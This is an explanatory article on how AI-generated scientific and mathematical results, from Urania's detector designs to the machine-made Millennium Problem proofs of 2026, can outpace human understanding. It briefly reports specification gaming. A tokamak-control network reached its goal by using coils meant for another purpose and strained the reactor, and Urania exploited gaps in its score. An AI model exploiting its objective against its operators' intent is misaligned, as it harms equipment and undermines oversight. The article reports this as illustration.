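# Loss of human understanding when AI systems make scientific discoveries

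## Knowing that a result is true and understanding why

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now produce scientific and mathematical results that people can check and often use before anyone can explain why they hold. Some systems do a single job, such as predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, while others carry out most of a research project. Scientists, mathematicians and philosophers disagree about how much science loses when correct results accumulate faster than people can understand them. The dispute rests on an old distinction between knowing that something is true and understanding why. Mathematicians had a version of this dispute in 1976, when two colleagues used a computer to settle a problem about colouring maps.

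*Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (Heidari and Mohseni, 2026) describes an imaginary oracle that answers every question correctly but never gives a reason. It might supply a vaccine against a new virus or a machine-checkable proof of an old conjecture. Most people would use the answers, and Heidari and Mohseni think they should. But nobody could explain why the vaccine works or carry on without the oracle.

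A person who takes the oracle's word gains what philosophers call knowledge by testimony, which is how people know many things, including their own date of birth. Understanding is harder to pass on. Heidari and Mohseni follow the philosopher Duncan Pritchard in treating it as an achievement that requires the inquirer's own grasp of the matter. A student can know from memory that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees, and comes to understand it by learning to draw the parallel line that proves it and to explain why the rule fails on the surface of a globe. People show that they understand a claim by explaining it, contesting it or applying it to a new case.

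Heidari and Mohseni divide understanding into three dimensions. Comprehension is the ability to explain a claim along with its assumptions, methods and limitations. Critical assessment is the ability to challenge the claim and, when necessary, reject it. Capability retention is a community's ability to keep using the relevant skills without depending wholly on one AI system. A research group can have some of these abilities without the others. For example, its members might be able to explain an AI-generated result fairly well after reading the AI's own explanation, yet have no idea where to look for a mistake in it. Heidari and Mohseni expect comprehension to remain feasible in many cases, but think that heavy reliance on AI more readily weakens critical assessment and capability retention.

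No scientist meets this standard for the whole of science, or even for one large field. The American geometer William Thurston, who won the Fields Medal in 1982, said thirty years later that mathematicians all have "clear understanding of a few things and murky concepts of many more", in remarks reproduced in *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics* (2019). A community can instead have collective understanding, in which members grasp different parts and at least one of them grasps each part. A biologist who relies on a statistical test may be unable to derive it, but can ask a statistician who can.

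Heidari and Mohseni consider the objection that scientists have always relied on the word of others. They answer that when scientists trust a human expert, someone in the community still understands the result, and colleagues can question that person and hold them to account. When an AI supplies a result that no human understands, there is no such person. That changes if the AI explains the result well enough for someone to grasp it, and Heidari and Mohseni allow that people can gain real understanding with an AI's help. They also cite the philosopher Kenneth Boyd's warning that the idea of group understanding becomes empty if no member of the group has to grasp anything.

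Collective understanding has to be maintained, because publishing results does not preserve it. In his 1994 essay *On proof and progress in mathematics*, Thurston recalls how his early work drove nearly everyone out of a field. He proved a series of dramatic theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, and published the most important ones in a style that assumed a great deal of background. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were advising one another to stay out of the subject, and graduate students stopped entering it. The theorems remained in print, but Thurston thought that by 1994 few mathematicians understood anything close to what had once been the state of the art. He attributed the decline partly to the difficulty of learning the proofs and partly to his mistaken assumption that his colleagues wanted answers. He found that they wanted to understand the subject themselves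 and to get credit for their own theorems.

The philosopher Paul Humphreys, writing about computer simulations, called a process epistemically opaque to a person who does not know all the steps that bear on whether its output deserves belief. Opacity therefore depends on the person. Long division is opaque to a small child but not to an accountant, and some computations have so many steps that no human could follow them. Jedlička (2026), in *Quo Vadis?*, lists epistemic opacity among the shortcomings of current AI systems, along with hallucination and limited robustness. Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, draws a comparison with chess, where even the strongest grandmasters cannot always explain why an engine ranks one move above another but trust the move because the engine wins. He worries that scientific theories could likewise give accurate predictions that no one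 can argue about, extend, or recognise as having failed.

A program whose workings nobody can follow may still produce a half-page proof that any mathematician can learn from. It therefore helps to classify findings separately from the systems that produce them, and Heidari and Mohseni offer two labels. A verified finding is a claim whose correctness someone has checked by methods the field accepts, such as independent replication or a formal check by software. An understood finding is a verified finding that members of the community can also explain, defend and contest. Doctors have long relied on treatments that were verified but not fully understood. They used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a complete account of its mechanism, and they still prescribe lithium without one.

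How much the gap between knowing that a result is true and understanding why matters depends on what one thinks scientific progress is. The philosopher Alexander Bird holds that science progresses by accumulating knowledge, so every correct answer from an AI system counts, even one that nobody can explain. Finnur Dellsén holds that science progresses by increasing understanding. Heidari and Mohseni side with Dellsén and call a verified finding that nobody can explain "potential" progress.

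### The four-colour theorem

Francis Guthrie was colouring a map of the counties of England in 1852 when he asked whether four colours are enough for every map if neighbouring regions must have different colours. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976 that they are. They described their method in an article for general readers. Wilson (2016) tells the history in *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem*.

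Part of the argument is short enough to include here, and it gives some idea of what it is like to understand a proof. Suppose a map has C countries, E borders and V points where borders meet, with exactly three borders meeting at each point (it is enough to prove the theorem for maps of this kind). Euler's formula states that C + V = E + 2, and 3V = 2E because every border has two ends. If each country with k borders is given the number 6 − k, these numbers add up to 6C − 2E, because every border belongs to two countries. By the two equations, this sum equals 12. Since the total is positive, at least one country must have a positive number, so it has five borders or fewer. Anyone who has followed these steps knows that every such map contains a country with at most five borders, and understands why.

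Alfred Kempe, a London barrister, based a proof on this fact in 1879. He supposed that some maps need five colours, took one with the fewest countries, and tried to show that it could not exist. His main tool was what mathematicians now call a reducible configuration. This is a group of countries such that any four-colouring of the rest of the map can be extended to the group, if necessary after swapping some colours. The smallest map that needs five colours cannot contain one, because the rest of the map would be small enough to colour with four, and that colouring could then be extended to the whole map. Kempe proved that a country with two, three or four neighbours is reducible. His argument for five neighbours contained an error, which Percy Heawood exposed in 1890.

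Appel and Haken replaced Kempe's short list of cases with a very long one. They needed a set of reducible configurations that was unavoidable, meaning that every relevant map contains at least one of them. To find it, they treated the numbers 6 − k as electrical charges and moved them between countries by fixed rules. Moving charge cannot change the total of 12, so some positive charge must remain, and the places where it can remain give the unavoidable set. In the end they did this part by hand, with 487 rules and about 10,000 cases.

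Computers tested the configurations for reducibility, which involves dealing with the colourings of the ring of countries around each one. A patient person can go through the 31 essentially different colourings of a ring of six, but a ring of fourteen has 199,291. The published proof contains 1,482 configurations, with rings of up to fourteen, and the project used about 1,200 hours of computer time. Wilson reports Appel and Haken's estimate that checking the output for one of the harder configurations by hand would take a person about five years of forty-hour weeks.

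When Haken presented the proof of the four-colour theorem in Toronto in August 1976, one observer expected an ovation but heard polite applause. Mathematicians told the observer that the computer's role made them uneasy. Some suggested that the print-outs might contain an error, and many hoped for a shorter proof. One head of department refused to let Appel and Haken meet his graduate students, arguing that no first-rate mathematician would now bother to look for a decent proof. The proof shows that an unavoidable set of reducible configurations exists by producing one. The mathematician Ian Stewart complained that this gives no reason why there should be such a set at all, which made the answer look to him like "a kind of monstrous coincidence".

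In "The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance" (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that a proof must be convincing, formalisable and surveyable, meaning that mathematicians can go through it and check it. No one had checked, or could check, every step of the reducibility computations in Appel and Haken's proof of the four-color theorem. Tymoczko concluded that they had produced a traditional proof with a gap, which they filled with the result of a well-designed experiment, and that mathematicians who accepted the theorem would be changing what they meant by "proof".

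Paul Teller replied that surveyability comes in degrees and varies with the reader, and that an argument does not stop being a proof because readers find it hard. Other critics observed that ordinary proofs also rely on calculation, which always has an empirical element because people make mistakes. These are good answers to the question of whether Appel and Haken had proved the theorem, but they do little to resolve Stewart's difficulty, since he could accept every step and still have no idea why four colours suffice.

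Thurston thought that this second complaint was the real source of the controversy, which reflected "a continuing desire for human understanding of a proof" and had little to do with doubt about the theorem or the proof. He compared it with the experience of people new to computers who print out the first 10,000 primes and then find that they did not want the list. He argued that mathematicians have no quota of theorems to fill and should measure their success by whether their work enables people to think more clearly about mathematics.

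Thurston's essay is often quoted without its context, as *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) notes. He was answering an article in which Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had criticised speculative work in mathematics and used his as an example. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn objected that understanding comes on many levels and that a mathematician of Thurston's power should be careful about generalising from what had satisfied him. Thurston's account of the four-colour episode is also slightly oversimplified. The mathematicians in Toronto did raise the possibility of a hidden error, and rumours of a serious mistake circulated again in the early 1980s. The rumours probably began when a German engineering student noticed a real but repairable error, which Haken took two weeks to correct.

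Mathematicians still came to accept the theorem. Heidari and Mohseni say this was partly because humans had designed the overall strategy and could understand both it and the program that checked the cases. Repeated checking also helped. The journal's referees went through the hand-made part from complete notes and tested the computer's part with an independent program. In 1994 Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas set out to read the whole proof, gave up after a week, and spent a year constructing their own along the same lines. Their proof needed only 633 configurations and 32 rules, and anyone could verify it on a home computer in a few hours. They had been troubled most by the part of the original done by hand, which was so complicated that nobody had independently checked all of it. They trusted the computations more, although Tymoczko had considered those the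 weak point.

In 2004 the French computer scientist Georges Gonthier checked the newer proof with Coq, a proof assistant, which is software that checks every logical step of a proof written in a formal language. Another proof assistant, Lean, checks many of the proofs that the AI company OpenAI released in October 2026. In *Formal Proof*, Gonthier saw "a hint of defeat" even in the triumph of 1976, because Appel and Haken had needed a machine to do the proof for them.

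The theorem does fairly well on the three dimensions. Specialists can explain the proof's strategy and say what each computation is for. They have challenged the proof and found small errors in it. They have also rebuilt it more than once. The most recent version in Wilson's account dates from 2008, when John Steinberger found a proof that uses only the simplest kind of reducibility. By this measure, the theorem is understood, although Stewart's question is still unanswered and Heidari and Mohseni treat understanding as a matter of degree.

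Others have imagined the same problem spreading across science. Ted Chiang's short story "Catching Crumbs from the Table", published in *Nature* in 2000, portrays human scientists who can no longer do original research and spend their careers interpreting the work of enhanced "metahumans". In "The End of Insight", a short 2006 essay, the mathematician Steven Strogatz cited the four-colour theorem as a case of knowing that something is true without knowing why, and feared that such cases would become normal.

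Appel and Haken at least planned their proof themselves. For a while in 1975, one of their programs produced strategies that they could not predict and thought cleverer than their own, but they later abandoned the program and finished that part of the proof by hand. Heidari and Mohseni point out that an AI-generated proof may come with no strategy that any human has understood.

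## How a result can arrive without an explanation

An AI-generated result can leave people without an explanation in at least four ways. A search program may return only a design that scores well. A trained neural network may predict accurately using patterns spread over millions of numerical settings. An argument may be too long or too disorganised for a reader to follow. A team of AI agents may complete a project through a long series of decisions that nobody reads.

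### Searching for a high score

Gravitational waves are ripples in space-time from events such as black hole mergers. The Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO) in the United States detects them by sending laser light down two four-kilometre arms at right angles and comparing the light that returns. A passing wave changes the length of one arm relative to the other by less than the width of a proton. At this precision the light itself adds noise, because photons arrive irregularly and their pressure shakes the mirrors. Physicists had always designed the layout of such detectors themselves, using computers only to tune the details. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023) used a search program called Urania to design the layout.

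They gave Urania a template, a physics simulator and a score. The template is a grid of beam splitters and mirrors with light sources around the edge. Even a three-by-three grid has up to 187 adjustable numbers, such as the distance between two mirrors or the share of light a mirror lets through. Making a mirror fully transparent has the same effect as removing it, so changing these numbers can turn one kind of instrument into another. The simulator calculates how well each version would detect a wave. The score combines sensitivity at 100 frequencies in a chosen band with penalties for putting too much laser power through the optics.

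Urania starts from thousands of settings, many of them random, and changes each one step by step in whatever direction improves the score. It keeps the better versions and removes parts that make no difference. After about 1.5 million processor-hours, Krenn and colleagues had 50 designs that beat Voyager, a proposed next-generation LIGO detector, although their totals for the separate targets add up to 59. To make the comparison fair, they first re-tuned more than 50 of Voyager's parameters for each target. In simulation, the best design for each of the four frequency bands beat the re-tuned Voyager's sensitivity by a factor of 2.2 to 5.3 at its peak.

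This procedure requires no reasons because it only compares scores. Krenn and colleagues noticed that the scores stayed almost flat for long periods, then jumped when the search found a new strategy. The search record shows when each jump happened, but someone still has to work out what the strategy was.

A score also covers only what people remember to include. When the researchers tested designs at fewer than 100 frequencies, Urania produced detectors with very narrow resonances at exactly those frequencies. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more dangerous case. Researchers trained a neural network by trial and error to control the magnetic coils of a tokamak, a type of fusion reactor, and it held the plasma stable for two seconds. It did this partly by using coils intended for another purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. The reactor's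 engineers agreed that the strategy was new and asked the team not to use it again. The team then retrained the network without access to those coils.

Adhikari told Quanta Magazine that the first detector designs were "not comprehensible by people" (*AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*). Even after his team had cleaned one up, he would have called it ridiculous if a student had brought it to him. The team took months to understand it. They set each component in turn to let through as much or as little light as possible, and kept the change if sensitivity hardly fell. They also replaced groups of mirrors with single mirrors that did the same job. They ended up with three designs simple enough to draw and explain.

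The general-use design contained a three-kilometre cavity between the main instrument and the light sensor. Fluctuations in the light push the mirrors, and the mirrors' movement leaves a trace in the outgoing light that is correlated with those fluctuations. The cavity alters the light so that the sensor measures a combination in which these disturbances largely cancel. Adhikari's team realised that the design probably relied on principles that Russian physicists had identified decades earlier but no one had pursued in an experiment. In support of this interpretation, Krenn and colleagues calculated that very little of the fluctuation in the light's amplitude would reach the sensor. Unlike the older scheme, the design also returns a little light from the cavity to the interferometer, which improves sensitivity at 30 Hz by a factor of 1.4.

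A second design, for observing supernovae, includes mirrors that weigh only 10 grams. According to Krenn and colleagues, these mirrors amplify the signal about a thousandfold by moving under the pressure of the light. The researchers tested this in the simulator by giving every mirror infinite mass, so that light could no longer move it, and the amplification disappeared. An explanation that correctly predicts the effect of such a change has much stronger support than one that is merely a plausible reading of a diagram.

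The third design, for the aftermath of neutron-star collisions, is the least intuitive, and the researchers accepted half the original sensitivity to get a simpler layout. Closer study also showed that the simplified designs with very short cavities had unacceptable thermal noise, which the score had not reflected, so the team reran the optimisation with a minimum length of five metres instead of ten centimetres.

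Physicists have explained only a small part of the collection. When the final paper appeared in 2025, *AI finds new ways to observe the most extreme events in the universe*, from the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light, reported that many of the program's tricks were "still completely alien" to the researchers. Even the explanation of the general-purpose design may not be settled. *Generative Optical Design*, from Adhikari's group, Caltech Experimental Gravity, attributes the design's advantage to an internal arrangement that offsets a frequency-dependent effect of the arms. That may be compatible with the explanation in the final paper, but it is not obviously the same.

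Other physicists have been less enthusiastic about the designs. Manni, Schwarze and colleagues (2025), in *Strain sensitivity enhancement in a Grover-Michelson interferometer*, remark that the fifty designs tend to need a lot of resources and to rest on less intuitive physics than designs worked out from first principles. Their own design replaces the central beam splitter with a component that sends light out of all four of its ports, including the one it entered by, so that light builds up in the arms. If the mirrors are perfect, their formula for the gain in power simplifies to ½ cot²(θ/2), where θ is a phase that depends on the positions of the mirrors. The noise, relative to the signal, falls by the square root of the gain. At their chosen setting of 0.06 degrees, it falls by a factor of about 1,350 compared with a basic interferometer that does not recycle its light. Real mirrors lose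 light, so the improvement would be smaller. The formula still shows why the angle must be small and what a different angle would do, which a list of 187 optimised numbers does not.

Krenn told Scientific American that he first took one result from an earlier program, MELVIN, for a bug. He then recognised it as a more complex relative of an experiment from the early 1990s, and he and his colleagues could generalise it at once. A later program proposed an unfamiliar way to entangle particles that had never interacted, and Krenn was again convinced that the result was wrong. His team confirmed the design mathematically, and in December 2024 a group led by Xiao-Song Ma of Nanjing University reported that they had built the experiment and that it worked.

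In all these cases, physicists already knew how each component behaved. They had to recognise known effects in a strange arrangement, which is hard, but they could take the arrangement apart and compare it with existing theories.

### Predicting from patterns in the weights

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, gives a protein's final shape but not the process by which it folds. It takes the sequence of a protein's amino acids, together with the sequences of related proteins, and returns a three-dimensional structure with an estimate of how reliable each part is. In a cell, forces between the chain's atoms and the surrounding water pull it through a series of intermediate shapes before it reaches that structure. A biologist can use AlphaFold's prediction to look for a place where a drug might bind and still not know how the chain folds, or why it sometimes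 folds wrongly.

The explanation is missing because of how the network was trained. DeepMind used structures that biologists had already determined by experiment, and adjusted the network's weights, the numbers that govern its calculations, until its predictions came close to the known answers. Any general rules it learned for connecting sequence to structure are spread across all its weights, and no one wrote them down. Researchers have begun to look for such knowledge inside trained models, with mixed success. Without that work, a biologist can examine many predicted structures and get no closer to the rule that links them.

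*Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) groups AlphaFold with GraphCast, a weather model that forecasts without explicit equations for the movement of air. It compares such systems to ancient astronomy. The Metonic cycle, for example, predicts the dates of new moons very well because 19 years are almost exactly 235 lunar months. People used it for centuries without a theory of gravity.

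Shalyt and colleagues use an argument from the philosopher Mario Bunge to explain why physicists should want more than good forecasts. Bunge argued that a theory which only relates inputs to outputs lacks "conceptual handles". If a theory with stated principles makes a wrong prediction, physicists can ask which principle is at fault, and the answer has sometimes led to a better theory. Developers can retrain a black-box predictor after it makes an error, but it has no stated assumptions for them to give up.

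A formula extracted from a machine-learning model can still lack an explanation. Kyle Cranmer, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, and his collaborators used machine learning to find an equation for the density of dark-matter clumps that fitted the data better than a human-made one. Cranmer told Quanta Magazine that it was "lacking the story about how you get there". Shalyt and colleagues would put such an equation at the stage of Kepler's laws, which described the orbits of the planets before Newton derived them from gravity. People can inspect the equation, test its limits and try to derive it, so they are better off than with the model's weights alone, but they still do not know why it holds.

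Designers can also combine a search with a predictive network. Krenn and colleagues suggested replacing their slow simulator with a fast neural network that imitates it, and *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors* (2025) takes up that idea. A researcher can run the winning design through the original simulator afterwards. Anyone who skipped that step would be relying on an unexplained design and on a score that wasn't calculated from explicit physics.

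### Arguments that nobody can take in

A proof can show that a claim is true without explaining why, even though it consists of reasons. Take the claim that n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every whole number n. Dividing n by 6 leaves a remainder of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, and it is enough to check those six numbers. They give 0, 0, 6, 24, 60 and 120, all multiples of 6, so the claim is true. This proof is complete, but a reader who follows it probably still doesn't know why the claim holds.

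But n³ − n also equals (n − 1) × n × (n + 1), the product of three consecutive whole numbers. Among any three consecutive whole numbers, at least one is even and exactly one is a multiple of 3, so the product is a multiple of 6. This version shows where the 6 comes from. It also suggests looking at the product of four consecutive whole numbers, which is always a multiple of 24.

Someone who has only the six-case proof can find the better one in a few minutes. If there are six thousand cases, or a chain of several hundred intermediate results, a reader may never find a better proof or know whether one exists. Poor organisation can also hide the explanation in a much shorter argument, for example when the one important idea sits in the middle of a routine calculation or the author introduces a definition without saying what it is for. A search for any correct proof does nothing in particular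 to avoid these faults.

Unlike AlphaFold's rules, every line of a proof is open to inspection, yet a reader can check them all and still not see why the result is true. This can happen without a computer, as the hand-made part of the four-colour proof shows. AI systems produce proofs faster, and the machine-made proofs of 2026 have raised the same difficulty on a much larger scale.

### Projects run by agents

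Research involves many choices that never appear in the published paper, such as which data to leave out, which comparison to run and when to give up on an idea. Colleagues can ask a doctoral student about the choices the student made, but to learn what AI agents chose, somebody would have to read the full record of their steps, if one exists.

Jeannot describes this as a move from craft to pipeline. A craftsman knows a whole job, from raw material to finished article, while a factory operator supervises a process that no single person fully grasps. Jeannot expects researchers who supervise AI agents to end up in a position similar to the operator's. He argues mainly from this historical parallel and does not trace a particular finding whose reasons were lost this way.

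For the detector problem, *ADAPT for Science* (Feng, Ni and colleagues, 2026) used agents based on two general AI models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, to write and repeatedly revise the programs that search for good detector settings. It ran 16 combinations of model, revision method and starting point. After each trial, the system turned the record of that trial into feedback for the next version, and it kept changes that improved the measured results. One of the search's own settings, which controls how long it keeps moving in its earlier direction, ended up at 0.7. Someone who went back through the trials to find out why might learn only that 0.7 had done better than the other values.

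That is a small project with a clear numerical goal. In a larger one, the agents might also decide what to measure and which anomalies to ignore, and a poor early decision could affect all the later work. The reasons for such decisions may be in the log in plain English, but nobody will contest them unless someone reads the log.

### Narrow tools and autonomous AI scientists

Urania and AlphaFold are scientific tools, each built for one kind of task. For Urania, people decided that supernovae were worth detecting, wrote the score, supplied the simulator and spent months on the explanation. Biologists choose which protein to put into AlphaFold and decide what to do with the predicted structure. Even if the tool is opaque, its output has to go through someone who knows the subject and wants to use it.

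When an autonomous AI scientist produces a result, there is no guarantee that any person understands it. Dharna and colleagues describe a system from 2024 that designs and runs its own experiments and writes complete papers, one of which later passed peer review at a workshop. Jeannot considers such systems different in kind from scientific instruments because they take over the researcher's work instead of speeding it up. If other AI systems then check the paper and build on it, its result could be verified and used without anyone having understood it. Science does not generally work this way yet. Dharna and colleagues stress that the successes so far have relied on carefully stated problems and strong checks, including experiments and automatic verifiers.

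A more autonomous system is not necessarily more opaque. Unlike AlphaFold, a general model can answer questions about its results, although its answers may not describe what actually produced them. It can also express its work in a form that people know how to read. For example, an engineer can follow and critique the search procedure that Feng and colleagues obtained. The procedure begins by testing each of 64 earlier designs once. It keeps four of the best and four chosen for their variety, gives each of the eight a three-minute run, continues with two, and spends the remaining time on one. The size of its steps shrinks according to the formula 0.05 + 0.95r², where r is the fraction of time left, so it makes large changes at the start and very small ones near the deadline.

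On eight detector layouts that the agents had not seen, the procedure reached an average loss of 0.204, where lower is better, against 0.452 for the best conventional method. Yet the detectors it produces are still lists of optimised numbers. When a general system uses a narrow search for part of its work, its results are opaque in the same way as the search's own. In one case the search reduced three branches of the instrument almost to nothing, which left a simpler device and gave physicists a starting point for explaining it. They would still have to work out why the remaining parts perform so well, which is the same task that Adhikari's team faced.

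Narrow tools can also become easier to understand. Krenn's group trained a language model to write short Python programs, each of which generates a whole family of quantum experiments instead of a single design. Physicists can read the program and see which structures repeat. Krenn told the University of Tübingen that understanding a solution from earlier systems often took days or weeks, "if we understood them at all" (*AI develops easily understandable solutions for unusual experiments in quantum physics*, 2026). He and his colleagues say the new approach is faster. If they are right, opacity depends more on the form of a system's output than on how general the system is, because a program that covers many cases has to encode what those cases have in common.

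Autonomy creates a different problem, because an autonomous AI scientist might write a clear explanation that no one needs to read for their work. With Urania, the designs were very hard to explain, but the physicists who ran it wanted an explanation and knew the instrument well enough to find one for three of the designs.

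## Machine-made proofs in 2026

Between May and November 2026, AI systems produced proofs for several of the best-known open problems in mathematics. In the most prominent cases, a computer confirmed the logic before any specialist had followed the whole argument. Three of the proofs concern Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million each since 2000. Before 2026, mathematicians had solved only one of the seven, the Poincaré conjecture.

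| Date | Problem | Who or what produced the proof | Form and length | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 May | Erdős's unit distance problem | An OpenAI model | Written proof | Outside mathematicians endorsed it in a companion paper |
| 8 September | Navier–Stokes equations, with an outside force | About 10,000 agents running an internal OpenAI model | 166-page paper and a Lean proof | Lean |
| 6 October | 372 open problems in many fields | An internal OpenAI model | 722 papers | Lean for about 300 main results, according to OpenAI |
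| 26 October | Kakeya conjecture | An OpenAI model | Written output | Experts began reading it after release |
| 26 October | Exponential Time Hypothesis | An OpenAI model | Written output | Experts began reading it after release |
| 26 October | Existence of Yang–Mills theory | An unreleased OpenAI model | 1,147-page manuscript and about 1 million lines of Lean | Lean, and a committee of five physicists |
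| 20 November | Riemann Hypothesis | Levent Alpöge with Anthropic's model Claude | About 17 million lines of Lean, no paper | Several proof checkers, run by independent groups |

### A counterexample in geometry

OpenAI (2026) announced the first of these results on 20 May. In 1946, Paul Erdős posed the unit distance problem, which is to find the largest number of pairs among n points on a flat surface that can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that this number grows only slightly faster than n.

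The standard arrangements were square grids. If neighbouring grid points are one unit apart, each point away from the edge has four others at distance one, which makes about 2n pairs. If the spacing is one-fifth of a unit, such a point has twelve, because 3² + 4² = 5² adds eight slanted directions, which makes about 6n pairs. Finer grids do better still, but the ratio of pairs to n grows more slowly than any fixed power of n.

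The model found an infinite family of arrangements with n^(1+δ) such pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. According to TensorFeed, the mathematician Will Sawin showed that δ can be 0.014. For a million points, the extra factor n^0.014 is only about 1.2, but it grows without limit, which is enough to refute the conjecture.

Mathematicians had reason to be suspicious of the first result. In October 2025 an OpenAI vice-president had claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems, and Thomas Bloom, who maintains a database of these problems, showed that the model had only found solutions already in print. But Bloom signed the companion paper to the first result (Live in the Future, 2026), so people who knew the subject vouched for it in the traditional way.

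In July Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, spent a weekend working with AI and found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when one set of polynomial formulas can undo another. A big advance followed a month later on Hadamard matrices, square tables of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Geordie Williamson of the University of Sydney says in a Guardian report, summarised in Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Μαθηματικά και τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026), that mathematicians quickly understood the first result and learned from it that they had been approaching the problem in the wrong way. The second, he says, came with no indication of how anyone had reached it.

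Also in August, OpenAI released solutions to ten open problems, produced by its then-unreleased model GPT-6 Astra. thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* lists new limits on how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space among the results. OpenAI published each solution with the model's own narration of its thinking. Anthropic reported a smaller result that month. Someone had asked Claude to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, and it failed but produced a partial result about the Riemann zeta function, which the hypothesis concerns. Two Anthropic mathematicians, including Alpöge, then studied the work to see what was new.

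### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow. The prize problem is to determine whether the flow of an incompressible fluid in three dimensions must stay smooth if it starts smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite in a finite time. Mathematicians call the second outcome a blow-up or singularity.

A much simpler equation shows how a blow-up can happen. Suppose a quantity u starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to its own square. After t seconds, u = 1/(1 − t), which is 2 at half a second, 10 at nine-tenths of a second, and infinite at one second. The motion of a fluid also feeds back on itself, but viscosity counteracts this by smoothing out differences in speed. For about 90 years no one could show whether the feedback is ever strong enough to cause a blow-up despite viscosity.

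OpenAI began its attempt on 1 September, after hearing rumours that others had resolved two Millennium problems. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) quotes the company describing the model it used as "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra". NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours and generated around 130 billion tokens, the small units of text a language model writes. NPR estimated the cost at $6–10 million, based on OpenAI's prices for its most advanced public model.

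On 8 September OpenAI released a 166-page paper and a Lean version of the proof in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The proof concerns a fluid that starts at rest and blows up while an outside force pushes it. The official problem statement permits such a force, as Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explains, but the question without a force remained open. OpenAI said it did not intend to claim the prize. The Clay institute said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled" and promised a "deliberately unhurried" review.

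Human mathematicians were already close. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent several years constructing blow-ups driven by a force. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge, who was working in a personal capacity, built on their work using AI tools, including OpenAI's. They released results on related fluid equations hours before OpenAI's announcement.

Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had drawn on drafts that he and Alpöge kept in Codex, the company's coding tool, though he wrote in his statement, "I am not accusing anyone of anything", as Smithsonian Magazine reported. He also alleged that OpenAI had offered him a place on its paper if he dropped Alpöge. OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had seen the pair's work before its release or that Buckmaster's prompts could have influenced the system. The researcher he accused of pressing him called his allegations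 "false and inflammatory".

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) said on the first day that the proof, if it held up, would be by far the most important one an AI model had found. Because the Lean code compiled, few mathematicians doubted the proof, but researchers later found that the code and the paper contain different proofs.

They complained that they could learn so little from the proof. James Maynard of the University of Oxford told NPR that it had been "very difficult to really extract any human understanding" from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, said the paper "is not written for humans". He wanted it to show which parts are important, which are routine and how each idea feeds into the others. He also thought the paper could help the field after serious rewriting.

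Buckmaster called the paper terribly written but admitted that his own AI-assisted results were not very well written either, because the announcement had forced him to publish early. Haste may therefore explain some of the difficulty.

On 11 September, 25 Fields Medal winners, including Maynard, published a statement about "misaligned goals" between AI companies and mathematicians. Ten days later, OpenAI announced an independent advisory group that would help it review and share new results but have no say in how fast the company pursued them.

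### The October releases

The next release was far larger, and each result in it took much less computing power. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, dated 6 October, estimates that the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI put the papers in a public online repository, with rules for revising and citing them, and added Lean proofs for many of the results. It also published ten summaries of the model's reasoning and statistics on how many problems the model had attempted.

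Reports of the release's size differ because they count different things. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, counts 722 papers on 372 open problems (Information Age, 2026). Understanding AI gives 706 results, which is probably also a count of papers because it is so close to 722. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites Quanta's figure of 377 mathematical results, most of which the model produced from a single prompt. People chose the problems, but they do not seem to have guided the argument for most of these results.

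Within days OpenAI had retracted three papers because of an elementary error and amended several others whose mistakes invalidated their results. Having only three retractions out of 722 papers is not much evidence of quality, since specialists had hardly begun to read them. Lee thought the errors pointed to insufficient vetting before publication. OpenAI said it had formalised about 300 of the main results, which left many papers that only a human reader could check.

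One of Lee's senior colleagues found that one of his favourite problems had been solved and tried to read the solution. He told her that if he had received it as a journal editor, it "would have gone straight into the bin". Other reactions she collected ranged from calling the release the most significant moment in mathematical history to comparing it to a pile of excrement on mathematicians' doorstep.

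Hugo Duminil-Copin, a French Fields medallist, said on the radio the next day that the papers had made him cry and had "annihilated" his field of research, according to Revue21's *Maths et IA*. Many of the problems he was working on had been solved at once. He recovered quickly and now sees a chance for mathematicians to spend more time explaining their subject to teachers, other scientists and the public. Bryna Kra of Northwestern University, a former president of the American Mathematical Society, thinks that the AI proofs she has examined obscure their ideas, and that developers train models to find answers, not to help people understand them, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος.

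On 26 October OpenAI announced solutions to three more problems. The first was the Kakeya conjecture. A Kakeya set contains a line segment of length one in every direction, and it can have zero area or volume. The conjecture is that such a set must still have the full dimension of the space around it. Mathematicians had proved this in up to three dimensions, and OpenAI said its proof covers any number of dimensions.

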